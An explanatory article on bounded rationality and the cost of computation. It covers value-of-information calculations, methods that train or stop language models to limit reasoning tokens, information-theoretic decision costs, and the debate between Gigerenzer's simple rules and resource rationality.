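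The best option to investigate can also depend on another option whose value is already known. In one of Hay and colleagues' examples, option A is worth either −1.5 or 1.5 and option B is worth either 0.25 or 1.75, with equal probabilities. Finding out the exact value of either subtracts 0.2 from the agent's total. If a third option is known to be worth 0, checking A first gives an average net gain of 0.05, while checking B alone has no benefit because B remains the best choice either way. If the third option is worth 1, checking B gives an average net gain of 0.175, because the agent can switch to the third option when B turns out to be worth 0.25.

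They also proved that under the best policy, the utility lost to computation is never more, on average, than the utility perfect information would add. An unlucky run can still exceed that limit, because if the evidence keeps returning to an even balance, each further simulation may look worthwhile, however many the agent has already run.

An agent can save effort by doing some work in advance. Suppose a chess program needs a million units of work to build a table of solved endgames, and the table then reduces the work for each such endgame from 5,010 units to 10. The table saves 5,000 units each time, so it is worth building if the program expects to use it more than 200 times. Looking for a better algorithm requires a similar calculation. *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011) shows that learning whether a particular algorithm is good has little value if the algorithm is probably bad.

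### Training language models to ration their reasoning

Developers often decide in advance how much a language model may reason. They may send easy questions to a smaller model, choose between a fast and a slow mode, or set a token limit. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) notes that these choices may not match needs that emerge only during reasoning.

De Sabbata and colleagues trained models to adjust the length themselves. Their reward for a piece of reasoning $z$ about question $x$, with correct answer $y$, is

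$$\ln \pi(y \mid x, z) - \ln \pi(y \mid x) - \gamma\, l(z)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives the correct answer, $l(z)$ is the length of the reasoning, and $\gamma$ is the price of length. Suppose reasoning raises the probability of the right answer from 20% to 80%, for a gain of 1.39. At a price of 0.005 per token, 100 tokens of reasoning would earn a reward of 0.89, while 400 tokens with the same effect would lose 0.61.

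For each question, the model wrote four pieces of reasoning. The researchers kept those with above-average rewards, trained the model on them, and repeated the process. After this training, Llama-3.1-8B used 146 tokens per question, compared with 215 after training with a similar method that rewarded only correct answers. Its accuracy was 63.5%, compared with 61.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. It also saved more tokens on easy questions than on hard ones. The models were small and the problems fairly short, so the result is only weak evidence about the long reasoning of current systems.

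Ni, Abulkhanov and colleagues (*Same Beliefs, Different Policies*, 2026) left the language model unchanged and trained a small network to help decide when to stop it. The network uses the language model's internal activations to predict whether an answer given now would be right, whether the final answer would be right, whether any later answer would be right, and whether the current answer matches the final one. A simple rule then weighs these predictions against a penalty per token to decide when to stop.

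Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right if it answers now and a 70% chance if it reasons for another 4,000 tokens. If we subtract a penalty of one percentage point from the expected gain for every 1,000 tokens, continuing gains 10 points against a penalty of 4, so the model should continue. If the penalty is five points per 1,000 tokens, the total is 20 and the model should stop. The predicted chances of being right are the same in both cases, so Ni and colleagues could change the penalty without retraining the network.

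Averaged over five sets of mathematics problems, the method used 41% fewer tokens with Qwen3-1.7B and 51% fewer with OLMo-3-7B-Think, without losing accuracy. The same networks, trained only on mathematics, also worked on programming, and the OLMo one worked on text-based games too. These figures use the best trade-offs found on the test questions, so a user who must choose a stopping rule beforehand may save less. The method also needs access to the language model's internal numbers, which companies that sell access to a model often don't provide.

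### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

A model that keeps checking its work can replace a right answer with a wrong one. Suppose each round of checking corrects 10% of a model's wrong answers but makes 5% of its right ones wrong. After one round, a model that starts at 50% accuracy rises to 52.5%, while one that starts at 80% falls to 78%. Further rounds bring both towards 67%, so the same checking helps the weaker model and harms the stronger one.

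*Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (2026) reports tests of early stopping in WebShop, a simulated online shop. A Nemotron model completed more tasks and used fewer tokens when it stopped reasoning early than when it reasoned in full. A Qwen model also used fewer tokens when it stopped early, but its success rate stayed about the same. The paper suggests that overthinking may explain the Nemotron result but does not establish this.

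It can also make sense for a model to stop when a problem looks hopeless. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) uses one threshold to stop when the model is confident and another to stop when it seems unlikely to find an answer. The user sets an acceptable risk of error, and the method calculates the thresholds from it. Stopping early on an unsolvable problem saves tokens, but the second threshold will sometimes stop the model when it was about to solve a problem.

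Better control over computation can lead an agent to use more of it. In *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), an agent used the results so far to decide explicitly what to do next. It outperformed agents without this step in every comparison at the main budget settings, across four benchmarks and three frontier models. It also used more of its budget and kept improving at budgets where the other agents often levelled off. Those agents apparently could not make use of the computation they had left.

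### Putting a price on information

Token prices are easy to measure, but the cost of a human decision, or of a single step inside a network, is not. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, instead charge for how far a decision departs from the chooser's default behaviour. If $q(a)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ by default, the chooser takes it with probability

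$$p(a) = \frac{q(a)\, e^{\beta U(a)}}{\sum_{a'} q(a')\, e^{\beta U(a')}}$$

The number $\beta$ measures how freely the chooser can use information. As $\beta$ grows, the chooser approaches a perfect maximizer, and at $\beta = 0$ it follows its default.

The formula follows from three assumptions about the cost of narrowing down a set of possibilities. The cost depends only on the probability of the part that remains, a less probable part costs more, and narrowing in two stages costs the same as doing it all at once. Only a logarithm meets all three conditions. Cutting the possibilities in half twice, for example, leaves a quarter of them and costs twice as much as doing it once. The formula above then gives the choice probabilities that maximize

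$$\sum_a p(a)\, U(a) - \frac{1}{\beta} D(p \,\|\, q)$$

where $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, here in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits).

Suppose two actions are equally likely by default, and one is worth 1 and the other 0. With $\beta = 1$, the chooser picks the better action 73% of the time and uses 0.16 bits of information. With $\beta = 3$, it picks the better action 95% of the time and uses 0.72 bits.

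In this model, occasional mistakes are worth making. At $\beta = 1$, the 0.16 bits carry a penalty of 0.11, which leaves an average of 0.62 after the penalty. Always picking the better action would take a full bit, and the penalty of 0.69 would leave only 0.31. Choosing at random would carry no penalty and average 0.50.

The default matters as much as $\beta$. If the chooser takes the better action only 1% of the time by default, it will take that action only 17% of the time even with $\beta = 3$. Someone who sees it choose badly could easily but wrongly conclude that it cannot tell the actions apart.

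The model measures the cost of a decision by how much it changes behaviour, which can be very different from how much work it takes. A choice between two equally likely moves in chess has a cost of at most one bit, even if finding the better move would take years. *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021) notes that this kind of model does not explain where the costs come from, which may suit an economist better than a psychologist. *Bounded rational decision-making from elementary computations that reduce uncertainty* (2019) treats this measure of cost as a special case within a wider family of possible costs.

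### Whether invented costs can excuse any behaviour

Critics object that any behaviour is optimal under some assumption about the effort involved. If a person keeps choosing the worse of two products, a theorist can say that comparing them takes too much effort. If the person then starts choosing the better one, the theorist can say that the effort has fallen. An explanation that can be adjusted to fit any choice doesn't predict which one the person will make.

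The mathematics makes it easy to present behaviour as optimal by adjusting the utilities. *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence* (Ortega and Braun, 2010) starts from the postulate that every pattern of behaviour has a matching utility function. If a chooser with an even default and $\beta = 1$ picks the apparently worse of two actions 90% of the time, a theorist can make this behaviour optimal by assigning that action a utility 2.2 higher than the other's.

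Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, describe the same problem from the point of view of an AI assistant. When a programmer rejects a suggested change to some code, the change may have been bad or too much trouble to check. In their model, the chance of acceptance depends on the value of the change minus the effort of checking it. A change with a value of 3 and an effort of 4 therefore has the same chance as one with a value of 1 and an effort of 2. The assistant can start to separate the two explanations by offering changes of different sizes. In their analysis, the programmer will probably reject the suggestions that reveal most about the effort of checking.

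The best reply to the critics is that a theorist must set the penalty for using resources before making a prediction. Suppose someone picks an action worth 1 over an action worth 0 in 73% of trials, which implies that $\beta$ is 1. If $\beta$ stays the same, the model predicts that they will pick the better action 95% of the time when it is worth 3. If they pick it only 80% of the time, the prediction has failed, and the theorist can't choose a new $\beta$ to fit the result. Similarly, if a language model has a stated penalty per token, an evaluator can check whether it would have scored higher by stopping earlier or later.

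Some successful predictions are weak evidence that the chooser uses its capacity well. *Choice at Finite Capacity* (Bhandari, 2026) shows that two standard properties of consumer demand follow from the exponential formula alone, even if arbitrary numbers replace the consumer's real preferences. One is that people tend to buy less of something when its price rises and they receive enough money to make up for the increase.

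### Simple rules and resource rationality

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that in an uncertain world, a rule that ignores information can predict better than a method that tries to use all of it, even when computation is unlimited. He therefore objects to treating simple rules as just a substitute for optimizing that takes less computation. Horvitz's argument for rough methods was different because it depended on the harm caused by delay.

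A rule can predict more accurately by ignoring some data. Suppose the manager of a new branch of a chain of shops wants to predict its average daily sales. Branches typically differ from the chain's average by 5 sales a day, and each branch's daily sales vary by about 20. After four days, the branch's own average is typically off by 10, so the chain's average is the better prediction. The branch's own average becomes more accurate only after more than 16 days.

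A statistician who knew both of these figures could do better still by combining the two averages, which would give a typical error of about 4.5 after four days. But a manager who has never seen another new branch may not know how much branches differ, and a bad guess could make the combined prediction worse than the simple rule. Gigerenzer's case is strongest in situations like this, where the chooser lacks the probabilities that an optimizing method needs. He therefore studies which rules work in which environments, without assuming that people calculate the best one.

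Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths answer that one can optimize the choice of rule. In their theory of resource rationality, the best rule a particular brain can run is the one with the highest expected value after subtracting the effort of using it. Griffiths relates this idea in *Humans* to Russell's bounded optimality, which also judges the program instead of each action. If the chain's average predicts better and takes less effort, it is also the resource-rational choice.

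This answer fits Gigerenzer's examples, but someone still has to know the environment well enough to calculate which rule is best. Lieder and Griffiths can leave that calculation to the scientist, or to evolution and learning, because they don't claim that people do it in their heads. The scientist needs a list of possible rules, a measure of the resources each one uses and a description of the environment, and a mistake in any of these can make a poor rule look optimal.

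If an engineer knows a language model's token price and has plenty of representative test questions, they can compare stopping rules and choose the best. When the model will be used in a new market or on a new kind of fraud, the test questions may not represent what comes next. A simple token limit may then outperform a finely tuned stopping rule, and the engineer can find out only by comparing both on new cases.
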